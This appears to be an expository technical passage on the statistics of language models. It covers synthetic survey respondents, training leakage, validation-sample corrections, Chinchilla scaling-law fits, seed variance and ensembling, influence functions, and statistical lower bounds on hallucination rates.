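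The synthetic answers correlated 0.28 (Gemini) and 0.26 (GPT-5-mini) with those of the people described. Most of the shortfall from 1 is unavoidable, because people's own answers correlate 0.44 with the estimated average for their profile, and even a perfect estimate of that average would correlate no better with them. The models' answers correlated 0.59 and 0.55 with the estimated average, while a perfect estimate would correlate close to 1. Any predictor that uses only the profile and correlates 0.59 with the average should correlate about 0.59 × 0.44 = 0.26 with individuals' answers, close to Gemini's 0.28.

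Richer descriptions help less than one might expect. *Digital twins* are synthetic respondents built from extensive data about one person, such as their answers to many earlier questions. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.46 between twins and the matched individuals in one of its studies, but Suchecki and Florès put the average over all 19 studies in that project at about 0.2. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) explains that accuracy scores can hide this weak correlation, because twins whose answers are near the human average on every question can score well without ranking people in the right order.

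Averages can be badly wrong too. In *Assessing the Human-Likeness of LLM-Driven Digital Twins* (2025), a study of trust in health care, the twins expressed about 1.4 standard deviations less distrust than people on two questions. Collecting more synthetic answers doesn't remove this kind of error. If human answers have standard deviation σ, the mean of n randomly chosen people has an expected squared error of σ²/n. A synthetic mean with bias b has an expected squared error of at least b², so it is at most as accurate as the mean of σ²/b² people, which is four people when the bias is half a standard deviation.

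Measured values can be about that low. *Synthetic social data* (2025) compared synthetic data from six models with the multi-country World Values Survey. One human respondent was closer to the population's views than the synthetic data in 47.5% of cases, two were closer in 60.8%, and sixteen were clearly more reliable.

### Whether models estimate group averages

Yang (2026), in *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data*, concedes that models do not reproduce individuals or the spread of their answers, but argues that many studies need only averages. The fitted model approaches the KL projection, under which the average answer is μ + ε, where μ is people's average answer and ε is a fixed bias due to misspecification. When ε is small, researchers can use the model's average in place of the human one.

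Some evidence favours this view. Madden's *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025) cites work by Hewitt and colleagues in which GPT-4 predicted the direction and relative strength of effects in a wide range of social science experiments, some of them unpublished. Its predictions were often more reliable than those of human experts. Suchecki and Florès cite a study of 57 product surveys in which a model ranked products by purchase intent almost as reliably as repeating the human survey would.

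Yang's proof, however, assumes that the training data is a representative sample of people's responses to the conditions under study. A corpus contains what people chose to write and publish, so it has reporting bias before any model is fitted to it. Yang calls representativeness the most stringent requirement and the one most likely to fail in practice. The theorem also excludes conditions absent from the training data. It describes a model fitted only by log loss, whereas most studies use post-trained models.

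The European results also show that, for those two models and 15 questions, ε is not small for every profile. If it were, the variance that profiles predict would be close to 0.19, but the measured values are 0.62 and 0.47. An error that is the same for every profile would do less harm, since it cancels when a researcher compares two groups.

Yang also argues that cheap synthetic answers increase statistical power. In one example, replacing 100 human responses with 1,000 synthetic ones raises the chance of detecting a small effect from 52% to over 99.9%. But the sample size in the convergence theorem is the number of training observations, not the number of answers generated by one fixed model, as in this example. Generating more answers gives a more precise estimate of μ + ε but doesn't change ε. Suppose a treatment has no effect, but the model's bias differs by 0.1 standard deviations between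 the treated and untreated conditions. With 10,000 answers per condition, the difference has a standard error of 0.014 standard deviations, so a significance test will almost certainly indicate an effect.

For similar reasons, Madden objects to treating a model's answers as draws from a human population. The spread of the answers reflects the model's weights and the sampling settings, so confidence intervals based on it are misleadingly narrow. Madden recommends comparing synthetic answers with human baselines registered in advance, separately for each subgroup. Madden also cites a method by Huang and colleagues that limits how many synthetic answers count towards an interval, depending on how well they match human data.

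Yang also proposes a check against at least 500 paired human answers, which rejects the model if its average bias is as large as the effect of interest. The average can hide errors that matter. For example, a bias of +0.3 in one condition and −0.3 in the other averages to zero but shifts the estimated effect by 0.6. A later step would probably catch this, but it compares the model's estimate with one from a full human study. In Yang's first worked example, the human study needs only 200 people, so the check uses more human answers than the study it is meant to replace. It could still reduce the total number of human answers needed if one check served many studies. However, Suchecki and Florès cite work by Boelaert and colleagues in which the direction of a model's bias varied unpredictably from topic to topic.

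### Training leakage

*Large Language Models* (Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan, 2025) sets out two conditions for using model outputs in research. One is for prediction, where a model forecasts an outcome from a text, and the other is for measurement, where a model labels texts in place of a careful human reader. Neither condition depends on how the model works internally.

Prediction requires no training leakage. Suppose a researcher tests a model on old news headlines to estimate how well it would forecast from new ones. If the old headlines were in the training data, and the model does better on text it was trained on, the test overstates its accuracy on new headlines. Ludwig and colleagues compare this to omitted variable bias. The omitted variable is whether a text was in the training data, and it affects both which texts the researcher tests and how well the model does on them.

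One test for leakage used descriptions of 10,000 bills introduced in the US Congress between 1973 and 2016. OpenAI's GPT-4o predicted from the description alone whether each bill would pass, and was right 91.2% of the time for the House and 92.5% for the Senate. This accuracy is weak evidence of leakage, because so few bills pass that always predicting failure would have been right 92.6% and 94.0% of the time. A second test gave much stronger evidence. GPT-4o was given the first half of each description and completed 344 of them word for word.

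Telling the model to ignore later information did not solve the problem. GPT-4o still completed 330 descriptions exactly. On 10,000 financial headlines from 2019, the instruction was followed by a rise in exact completions from 60 to 73. Ludwig and colleagues also cite an experiment by Sarkar and Vafa, who asked Meta's Llama 2 to predict companies' risks from earnings calls from September to November 2019. More than a quarter of its answers mentioned Covid-19.

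The safest remedy is to fix the model before the test texts exist, for example by using a model whose weights are public and testing it only on documents published after the weights were released. Confidential records that were never public also work. A researcher can also draw a random sample from a known collection, such as all economics papers published between 2000 and 2020, because a random draw does not depend on what the developer collected. The result then applies to that collection, including any part the model has memorised, but not to next year's papers.

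### Correcting model labels with a validation sample

In measurement, the estimand is what a researcher would find by having an expert read and label every document. Ludwig and colleagues prove that a model's labels can replace the expert's in every possible analysis only if the two always agree. High accuracy is not enough, because the remaining errors may be related to the variables under study. Ludwig and colleagues had five OpenAI models label financial headlines as good, bad or neutral news, using nine versions of the prompt, and related the labels to stock returns. The choice of model and prompt changed the size of the estimated relationship and sometimes its sign.

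Their solution is a validation sample, a random subset of the documents that people label by hand. It shows how far the model's labels are off, and the researcher subtracts the estimated error. They present the correction for regression coefficients. For a simple average, with model labels ŷ on N documents and hand labels y on n of them, it becomes

$$\hat\theta=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat y_i+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(y_j-\hat y_j\right).$$

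If the model's labels are too high on average, the second term is negative by the same amount in expectation. The estimate is therefore unbiased no matter how inaccurate the model is, as long as the hand-labelled documents are a random sample.

Suppose a model labels 10,000 documents as containing a complaint (1) or not (0), and its labels average 0.42. On 500 hand-labelled documents, the true label minus the model's label averages −0.05. The corrected estimate is 0.42 − 0.05 = 0.37.

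Let the individual corrections have a standard deviation of 0.4, which means that the model is wrong on about 16% of documents. Treating the two averages as independent, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.4^2}{500}+\frac{0.42\times 0.58}{10{,}000}}\approx 0.019.$$

The 500 hand labels alone would give a standard error of √(0.37 × 0.63/500), or about 0.022. The model's labels therefore add as much precision as roughly 180 more hand labels. Without the correction, the 95% confidence interval would be much narrower, from 0.41 to 0.43, and would exclude the corrected estimate.

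Nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the validation sample. Even with unlimited model labels, the standard error would fall only to 0.018. In this example, if the model mislabels more than about 22% of documents, the corrected estimate is less precise than an estimate from the hand labels alone.

Ludwig and colleagues tested the correction on the congressional bills, which trained annotators had sorted by policy topic. In each of 1,000 simulated studies, they drew 5,000 bills and revealed the human labels for 250. Uncorrected estimates were substantially biased for most combinations of model, prompt and question. Corrected estimates were close to unbiased, their 95% intervals contained the target about 95% of the time, and on average they were more accurate than estimates from the 250 human labels alone. The correction also makes it harder to get a preferred result by trying different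 prompts, because every corrected estimate is an estimate of the same quantity.

The same formula applies to simulated survey respondents, with human answers as the validation sample. Ludwig and colleagues recommend using synthetic respondents this way, to extend a human sample, but the European figures suggest that the gain would often be small. Gemini's answers have 0.89 times the variance of the human answers and correlate 0.28 with the matched person's answers, so the corrections have about 1.36 times the variance of the human answers. Adding unlimited synthetic answers to 500 human ones would then reduce the precision to that of about 370 human answers alone.

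Multiplying the synthetic answers by a constant in both terms of the formula avoids this loss and keeps the estimate unbiased. With the best constant, about 0.3, the variance of the corrections falls to 1 − 0.28² = 0.92 of the human variance, and the combined sample is as precise as a sample of about 540 people. These figures are based on averages over 15 questions, and the gain would be larger on questions where the model's answers track individuals' answers more closely.

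## How estimation error divides and shrinks with scale

A trained model's expected log loss exceeds the entropy of text because the model can represent only a limited set of distributions, its training corpus is finite, and training does not find the exact best fit. More parameters, text and computation reduce these errors at different rates. The scaling laws that developers use to plan training runs also give a rough estimate of how much each error contributes.

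### Four parts of the loss

Let f\* be the true distribution of text and f_N the best model with N parameters, which is the KL projection. Let f̂ be the model with the lowest possible loss on a particular corpus, and f̄ the one that training actually produces. If L is expected loss on new text, then

$$L(\bar f)=\underbrace{L(f^*)}_{\text{entropy}}+\underbrace{L(f_N)-L(f^*)}_{\text{approximation}}+\underbrace{L(\hat f)-L(f_N)}_{\text{estimation}}+\underbrace{L(\bar f)-L(\hat f)}_{\text{optimisation}}.$$

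Approximation error and estimation error are never negative, but optimisation error can be. The model f̂ has the lowest loss on the corpus but not necessarily on new text, so a run that stops early can produce a model with lower loss on new text than f̂.

Nobody can find f̂ for a large language model. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, therefore combine estimation and optimisation error in one term. Their formula for a model with N parameters trained on D tokens is

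$$L(N,D)=E+\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}.$$

E stands for the entropy of text, A/N^α for approximation error, and B/D^β for the combined error from training on a finite sample for a finite number of steps.

These labels are an interpretation, because the fit only measures how total loss changes with N and D. Any error that stays constant over the tested range ends up in E. Unlike the classical d/(2n) rule for estimation error, the data term does not grow with the number of parameters, and its fitted exponent is far below 1.

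### The Chinchilla fit and its correction

Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 to 500 billion tokens. Training takes about 6 arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so with a fixed compute budget, a larger model must train on less text. Kaplan and colleagues (2020) had advised using a tenfold increase in compute for 5.5 times as many parameters and 1.8 times as many tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that both should grow by the same factor, about 3.2. They tested this with Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens. It outperformed Gopher, which had four times as many parameters and used the same compute.

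Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, disputed the fitted formula. They recovered 245 data points from the positions and colours of dots in a published graph, set aside five outliers and fitted the formula again. They found that the original paper had rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. They also found that the fitting program had stopped too early, because it averaged the errors instead of summing them, which made the improvements small enough to count as convergence.

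The table applies both sets of unrounded estimates to Chinchilla's size. Losses are in nats per token, where a nat is about 1.44 bits.

| Part of the loss | 2022 fit | 2024 refit |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy, E | 1.693 | 1.817 |
| Limited family, A/N^α | 0.085 | 0.081 |
| Limited data and training, B/D^β | 0.142 | 0.075 |
| Total | 1.921 | 1.974 |

The totals differ by only 0.05 nats, but the entropy estimates differ by 0.12 and the refit almost halves the data term. A higher E can offset a smaller data term, so the sum is better determined than its parts. In the refit, E has a standard error of 0.03, and B is estimated at 2,085 with a standard error of 1,293.

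The two fits also imply different training plans. Doubling the tokens takes as much compute as doubling the parameters. Under the 2022 fit, doubling Chinchilla's tokens would lower the loss by 0.026 and doubling its parameters would lower it by 0.018, so the model should have been smaller and trained on more text. Under the refit, either change would lower the loss by about 0.017, so Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter was close to the best. Two other methods in the original paper also supported that ratio. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found that the ratio still holds despite an ambiguity of up to 15% in the published parameter counts.

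The larger dispute was about precision. Hoffmann and colleagues reported that the best number of parameters grows as compute to a power between 0.454 and 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that an interval this narrow would require about 600,000 training runs, and their own 80% interval is roughly 50 times as wide. The original interval came from the bootstrap, which refits the curve to many resampled versions of the data. Each refit stopped early, so the estimates barely moved from their starting values. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) recovered 115 points from the original paper and also obtained an interval more than forty times as wide as the published one. Besiroglu and colleagues find that, with realistic uncertainty, the best ratio for runs of 10²⁶ operations or more could be from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter.

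Even a careful fit can leave forecasts at much larger scales uncertain. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) applied the standard procedure to four published sets of training runs, including the Chinchilla reconstruction. They then searched for other curves that fitted at least as well and compared their forecasts at 300 times the largest compute in the data. The forecasts of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by factors of 14 to 146. Part of this spread arose because the standard fits were poorly optimised, with errors 2% to 180% above the minimum. But in a synthetic example, forecasts from two curves within 1% of the best possible fit still differed by a factor of 75. These ranges are not confidence intervals, because they show the most extreme forecasts among well-fitting curves without weighting the curves by how probable they are.

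### Exponents from the statistics of language

Fitting a scaling law to losses gives the values of its exponents but does not explain them. In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) derive the data exponent from two properties of text.

One is how quickly correlations between tokens fade with distance. Suppose the strongest correlation between tokens n positions apart falls like n^(−δ). A corpus of D tokens measures correlations with an error of about D^(−1/2), so a correlation stands out from the noise only up to a distance of about

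$$n^* = D^{1/(2\delta)}.$$

The other property is how much a longer context helps. Given the previous n tokens, the remaining uncertainty about the next one falls towards its limit like n^(−γ). If a model can make good use of context up to n\* and none beyond it, its excess loss is proportional to

$$(n^*)^{-\gamma}=D^{-\gamma/(2\delta)}.$$

For TinyStories, Cagnetta and colleagues measured γ = 0.325 and δ = 0.88, which gives an exponent of 0.185. For a set of Wikipedia articles, γ = 0.265 and δ = 0.94 give an exponent of 0.141. At these exponents, halving the excess loss takes about 40 times as much data for TinyStories and about 140 times as much for the Wikipedia articles.

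Small transformers trained from scratch on the two datasets matched these predictions well. Their loss curves for different context lengths also collapsed onto a single curve after rescaling, as the theory predicts. But the test is not completely independent of training, because the team could not estimate the uncertainty given long contexts by counting and instead estimated γ from the losses of its best-trained models. Several architectures gave similar values, which suggests that γ is mostly a property of the text.

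The experiments reached useful contexts of only a few tens of tokens, far shorter than those current models use. The exponents also can't be compared directly with Chinchilla's β, because Cagnetta and colleagues rescale the whole loss, while the Chinchilla formula first subtracts E.

*From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (Dębowski, 2025) starts instead from Zipf's law, which holds that a word's frequency falls as a power of its rank. Under explicit assumptions, vocabulary then grows as a power of text length, the entropy of long passages follows the same pattern, and limits on data, parameters and compute produce power laws in the loss. Cagnetta and colleagues call the construction highly stylised and doubt how well it captures long-range dependence. Both derivations imply that scaling exponents depend on the text, so a law fitted to one corpus need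 not hold for another.

### New text and repeated text

Hoffmann and colleagues did not need a separate test set to measure these losses. In one-pass training, each batch of text is new when the model first predicts it. The current parameters, θ, depend only on earlier batches. If the new batch x is an independent draw from the same distribution, then

$$E[\ell(\theta,x)\mid\theta]=L(\theta),$$

where ℓ is the loss on the batch before the model updates on it. The training loss is therefore an unbiased estimate of the loss on new text. It is a noisy one, so researchers usually average it over neighbouring steps. This introduces a slight upward bias while the loss is falling, because some of the averaged values come from earlier, worse models.

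The argument fails if the corpus contains duplicates, and it applies only to text like the training mix. DeepMind also reused some text in training Chinchilla, going through Wikipedia 3.4 times and the main web collection 1.24 times over 1.4 trillion tokens. At the same proportions, a run of 500 billion tokens would have repeated only Wikipedia, which made up 1% of the mix.

On a second pass, the parameters already depend on the text, so training loss tends to underestimate test loss, and researchers need held-out documents to measure it. Repeated text also adds less information. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) summarises an influential 2023 result, which found that text repeated for up to about four passes is almost as useful as new text, that gains continue until roughly 16 passes, and that they end at about 40. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*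 (2026) finds that the four-pass rule holds only for models of around 3 billion parameters trained near Chinchilla's ratio of tokens to parameters. Larger models, and models with more tokens per parameter, should be trained for fewer passes.

The 2023 law also wrongly assumed that more repetition never hurts. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, trained models on only 200 million tokens of web text, and test loss began to rise after enough passes. Even with the number of passes tuned for each size, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

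Bryant (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, traces the problem to the Chinchilla formula, which uses D for both the number of tokens a model processes and the number of distinct tokens available. These numbers differ when the model makes more than one pass over the data. Bryant's replacement formula has separate terms for too little capacity, too little training and overfitting. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) keeps the Chinchilla terms and adds an overfitting penalty, which is larger for bigger models and smaller corpora. In its experiments, strong weight decay, which shrinks the parameters towards zero, reduced overfitting by about 70%. Like smoothing, weight decay adds some bias to reduce variance.

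### Differences between training runs

Training variance has two sources, since a different corpus or a different random seed would give a different model. The seed is the number that determines the initial weights and the order of the data. Researchers usually measure only the variation between seeds, because they cannot easily collect another corpus of comparable quality.

Total loss varies little between repeated runs. *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining (2026)* repeated runs of a model with 124 million parameters, changing either the initial weights or the data order. Its figures imply that the losses of two such runs differed by 0.011 to 0.016 on average. Doubling Chinchilla's data would lower loss by a similar amount, 0.017 under the refit, so a single pair of runs is weak evidence for an improvement of that size.

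Benchmark scores and individual answers are less stable. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) extended the Pythia models to 50 runs, with ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Average accuracy was consistent across seeds, except in two runs of the largest model whose loss had spiked during training. But models trained with different seeds often answered the same multiple-choice question differently. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's κ, was about 0.5, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. If two models would agree by chance on 25% of questions, a κ of 0.5 means they agree on 62.5%.

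At 1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion training tokens, *Physics of Language Models* (2025) found large differences in benchmark accuracy across eight seeds, although loss on Wikipedia was fairly stable. Accuracy still differed substantially between runs that used the same data order and differed only in their initial weights. Models with nearly equal loss can therefore make quite different errors.

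### Averaging separately trained models

When models make different errors, averaging their predictions can reduce the loss. Kim and colleagues trained K models that differed only in their seed, averaged their log probabilities for each token, and rescaled the resulting probabilities to sum to one.

Suppose only "Canberra" and "Sydney" can come next. One model gives them probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and another gives 0.5 and 0.5. The geometric means are 0.671 for "Canberra" and 0.224 for "Sydney". Dividing each by their sum, 0.894, gives 0.75 and 0.25.

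| Next word | Average loss of the two models | Loss of their average | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 0.399 | 0.288 | 0.112 |
| Sydney | 1.498 | 1.386 | 0.112 |

Whichever word occurs, the reduction is minus the logarithm of 0.894, the sum before rescaling. That sum never exceeds one, and equals one only when the models agree, so averaging never does worse than the members do on average.

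This is a case of a bias–variance decomposition for log loss, which *A Broader Look at Model Merging* (2026) sets out. Let p be the prediction of a randomly chosen training run, and let p̃ be the rescaled geometric mean over all possible runs. If y is the token that occurs, then

$$E[-\log p(y)] = -\log\tilde p(y) + E[KL(\tilde p\,\|\,p)].$$

The first term on the right is the loss that remains after averaging infinitely many runs, including the bias and the unavoidable randomness of text. The second term is the training variance. Averaging K independent runs reduces this variance to roughly 1/K of its original size, because independent deviations tend to cancel. Errors that every run shares do not cancel, because they are already part of p̃. These include errors due to the particular corpus, since all the runs here train on the same one. If the corpus over-represents green bananas, for example,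 every run assigns them too much probability.

Kim and colleagues found that when they averaged K models, the excess loss fell at a rate close to 1/K. A single model with 300 million parameters had a loss of 3.57, and they estimated that the loss would approach 3.34 as more such models were averaged. The loss for K models is therefore roughly 3.34 + 0.23/K, or about 3.42 for three models. They estimated that a single model, however large, could reach only 3.43, even with well-tuned weight decay.

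Averaging removed about 0.23 nats of variance, far more than the differences of around 0.01 in total loss between runs. The two figures come from different experiments, and training on a small, repeated corpus probably increases variance. They also measure different things. Total loss is an average over many tokens, so two runs can have almost the same total loss even when most of their individual predictions differ.

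A group of models needed different settings from a single model to do its best. Allowing each member more passes over the text and less weight decay lowered the estimated limit from 3.34 to 3.27. These settings make each member overfit more, which suits a group because averaging can remove variance but not bias. With larger members, the estimated limit fell to 3.17. According to Kim and colleagues, the standard recipe would need about five times as much text to match that.

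That estimate extrapolates from groups of at most five models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. The largest corpus had 1.6 billion tokens, while developers of leading models train on trillions. Training K models also takes K times the compute, which might be better used on one larger model when new text is plentiful. *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (Baron, Berman and colleagues, 2026) finds that averaging becomes worthwhile when text is scarce. On 100 million tokens, an earlier recipe reached its lowest loss, 3.35, at about 10¹⁹ operations, and the loss rose with more compute. With better-tuned settings and averaging, the loss was 3.27 with the same compute and below 3.20 with ten times as much.

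Running several models for every answer takes a lot of compute. Kim and colleagues trained one small model on a mixture of the original text and text generated by a group of eight models. The small model kept 83% of the group's improvement. Unlike combining several models, voting over repeated answers from one model does not reduce training variance.

### Influence functions

Averaging over seeds does not show how much a prediction depends on a particular document. Removing the document and retraining would test this directly, but doing so for every document in a corpus would take far too much compute. Influence functions approximate the result without retraining.

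Let θ̂ minimise the average loss over n documents, let g be the gradient of the loss on document z at θ̂, and let H be the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. Removing z changes the parameters by approximately

$$\hat\theta_{-z}-\hat\theta\approx\frac{1}{n}H^{-1}g.$$

Multiplying this change by the gradient of an output, such as the log probability of an answer, gives the document's estimated effect on that output.

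The sample mean provides a simple check. The numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10 have a mean of 4, which minimises the average of (x − θ)²/2. For this loss H = 1, and the gradient for the number 10 is 4 − 10 = −6. The formula predicts that removing 10 will change the mean by −1.5, while the true change is −2. The predicted change is (n − 1)/n times the true change, so the error hardly matters in a large sample.

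In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), Grosse, Bae and colleagues at Anthropic applied the method to models with up to 52 billion parameters. The most influential passages for small models often shared words with the prompt and answer, while those for larger models more often shared a theme, sometimes in another language. A passage had much less influence if the phrase matching the answer came before the phrase matching the prompt.

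These results rely on several approximations. H is too large to invert exactly, and in a transformer it has no inverse, as with the rotated attention matrices. Researchers therefore replace H with a simpler matrix and add a small constant to that matrix's diagonal. Grosse, Bae and colleagues also searched only part of the corpus and left out the attention weights.

A more basic weakness is that training does not reach an exact minimum, and a fresh run may end at quite different weights. In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022), Bae, Ng and colleagues found that influence estimates for neural networks often match actual retraining poorly. The estimates are much closer to the effect of continuing training from the current weights with less emphasis on a document, while keeping the model's predictions close to their current values. An influence score therefore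 describes how sensitive one trained model is to a document, and may not predict how a model retrained without that document would behave.

Retraining is also a poor way to check the scores. In a large corpus, one document's effect is usually much smaller than the difference between two runs with different seeds, so researchers would need to average many runs with the document and many without it.

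## Rare facts and the rate of false statements

A training corpus contains some facts thousands of times, many others only once, and many more not at all. A model fitted to it assigns probability to statements that are not in the corpus, and some of those are false. Researchers call a language model's plausible falsehoods hallucinations. For facts that cannot be inferred from other facts, the share that occur only once in the corpus indicates how often a calibrated base model will produce hallucinations.

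### The Good–Turing estimate

In a sample of n independent observations of facts, the missing mass is the total probability of the facts that don't appear. It is also the chance that the next observation will be a new fact. One way to estimate it is to remove each observation in turn and check whether the same fact appears among the rest. There is no match exactly when the fact occurs only once in the sample, so the fraction of checks without a match is the number of facts that occur once, divided by n. This is the Good–Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953, building on an idea of Alan Turing's.

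A fact with probability pᵢ is absent from all n observations with probability (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ, and it occurs exactly once with probability npᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹. If N₁ is the number of facts that occur once, then

$$E[\text{missing mass}]=\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^n,\qquad E\!\left[\frac{N_1}{n}\right]=\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^{n-1}.$$

The two sums differ only in the exponent. The estimate is slightly too high on average, but by no more than 1/n.

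If a corpus contains 10,000 recorded facts, counting repeats, and 2,000 of them occur only once, the missing mass is about 0.2, so the next recorded fact has roughly a one in five chance of being new. This estimate gives the total probability that smoothing should reserve for new facts. It does not identify the missing facts or determine how many there are, since the 20% could be spread across 5,000 facts or a million rarer ones.

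The Good–Turing estimate can fail when observations depend on one another, as they do in text. Suppose every obituary in a collection appears twice in a row. No birthday occurs only once, so the estimate is zero, although the next obituary may well contain a new birthday. In *Next-token functional estimation*, Nakul, Muthukumar and Pananjady (2026) simulated a process that tends to repeat its current state and found that the estimate's error did not shrink as the sample grew. Their remedy is to hide a window of observations after the one being tested, so that nearby copies cannot make it look familiar.

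### Falsehoods from a calibrated model

In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2024) connect the missing mass to false statements. They consider arbitrary facts, such as what a particular person ate for lunch last Tuesday. They assume that each training document contains at most one such fact, that every fact in the corpus is true, and that the model generates text without a prompt.

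The theorem also assumes that true statements are sparse, meaning that false ones vastly outnumber them. Finally, it assumes that unseen statements are equally likely to be true, given the corpus, and have equal expected probability, so nothing in the corpus helps a model pick out the true ones.

Calibration here applies to whole statements. A model is calibrated if, for every p, the statements to which it gives probability p have an average probability of p under the true distribution. Calibration on single words would not be enough. Kalai and Vempala point out that trigram models, which predict each word from the two before it, are calibrated in that sense but mostly generate gibberish.

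A calibrated model has to place about as much probability on unseen statements as the true distribution does. Calibration lets it average over statements that it treats alike, but the few statements in the corpus can absorb very little of the missing mass this way. Since nearly all unseen statements are false and the model cannot tell which are true, nearly all of this probability falls on falsehoods. With probability at least 99%,

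$$\text{falsehood rate}\ \ge\ \frac{N_1}{n}-\text{miscalibration}-300\,\frac{\text{number of true statements}}{\text{number of false ones}}-\frac{7}{\sqrt n}.$$

For the corpus of 10,000 facts, the last term is 0.07. If the model is perfectly calibrated and true statements are rare enough to ignore, at least 13% of its statements are false. With a million facts and the same share occurring only once, this minimum rises to 19.3%.

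Kalai and Vempala also prove that the lower bound on the falsehood rate cannot be raised much in general. A program can divide a probability of N₁/n equally among all unseen statements and the rest equally among the seen ones. This program is nearly calibrated and has a falsehood rate of at most N₁/n, though it would be useless as a language model.

The bound applies separately to each type of fact. If half of all posts about lunches occur only once, a calibrated model should invent about half of the lunches it reports. But CVs, indexes and reference lists repeat the titles of published papers, so Kalai and Vempala see no statistical need for models to invent references. They suggest limited model capacity as one possible cause of this notorious failure. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (Miao and Kearns, 2025) reports simulations in which the rate of false statements rose roughly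 linearly with the share of facts that occur once.

### The reduction to classification

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) derive a more general bound by comparing generation with a yes-or-no test. They asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

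An example with 1,000 people shows how the bound works. Writers mention all of them equally often, and the corpus gives the birthdays of 800. Each possible statement pairs a person with a date. The set V of valid statements has 1,000 members. The set E of errors has 364,000, since each person has 364 wrong dates in a 365-day year. The training distribution p assigns each valid statement a probability of 1/1,000 and each error zero. The error rate err of a model p̂ is the total probability it assigns to E.

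The yes-or-no test asks whether a statement is valid. Half of its questions are valid statements drawn from p, and half are errors drawn uniformly from E. A language model can serve as the classifier if it labels a statement valid whenever p̂ gives it a probability above 1/|E|, here 1/364,000. Its misclassification rate on this "is it valid" test is err_iiv. The bound is

$$\text{err}\ \ge\ 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}-\frac{|V|}{|E|}-\delta,\qquad \delta=|\hat p(A)-p(A)|,$$

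where A is the set of statements that the classifier labels valid. The term δ is a measure of miscalibration at a single threshold. Training on log loss tends to keep it small, because if δ were not zero, rescaling the probabilities of the statements in A would lower the loss.

Suppose the model gives each of the 800 recorded birthdays its correct probability, 1/1,000. For each of the other 200 people, it spreads 1/1,000 evenly over all 365 dates, so each date gets 1/365,000, just below the threshold. The classifier therefore rejects 200 true birthdays, or 20% of the valid half of the test, and makes no mistakes on the other half, so err_iiv = 0.1. Both p and p̂ give the recorded birthdays a total of 0.8, so δ = 0, and |V|/|E| is 1/364, or about 0.003. The bound is then 0.197, while the model's actual error rate is 0.2 × 364/365, or 0.199.

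The bound follows from splitting the errors into those the classifier accepts and those it rejects. Twice err_iiv is the share of valid statements that the classifier rejects, 1 − p(A), plus the share of errors that it accepts. Each accepted error has a probability above 1/|E|, so their total probability is at least their share of E. The rejected statements have a total probability of 1 − p̂(A), which is at least 1 − p(A) − δ. Valid statements account for at most |V|/|E| of that total, and errors account for the rest.

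Kalai and colleagues also prove a version for prompts in which "I don't know" is a valid answer. Let s be the share of N training examples whose prompt occurs only once with an actual answer. For birthdays, with 99% probability,

$$\text{err}\ \ge\ s-\frac{2}{364}-\frac{35+6\ln N}{\sqrt N}-\delta.$$

This version of the bound needs far more data to be useful. With 10,000 examples, the third term is about 0.9, so a singleton share of 0.2 gives no positive lower bound on the error rate. With 10 million examples, the term is 0.04, and a calibrated model with the same singleton share has an error rate of at least 15%.

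The reduction also covers errors unrelated to rare facts, since anything that makes classification hard raises err_iiv. A trigram model predicts each word from only the previous two, so it cannot distinguish "She lost it and was completely out of" from "He lost it and was completely out of". If the right endings are "her mind" and "his mind" and the two prompts are equally common, the model is wrong at least half the time. More data would not help, because the model family is too limited. Kalai and colleagues also attribute DeepSeek-V3's count of two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK" to a poor model. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning first, spelled out the word and found one D.

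### Giving up calibration

When δ is large, errors are no longer guaranteed, but a model may still make them. The table compares three models that all reproduce the 800 recorded birthdays but differ in how they treat the other 200 people.

| Treatment of the 200 people | Probability on unseen statements | δ | Guaranteed error rate | Actual error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spreads probability over all dates | 0.2 | 0 | 0.197 | 0.199 |
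| Never mentions them | 0 | 0.2 | None | 0 |
| Picks one date for each at random | 0.2 | 0.199 | None | About 0.199 |

The model that picks dates at random is about as badly calibrated as the model that gives no answer, but it is wrong as often as the calibrated model.

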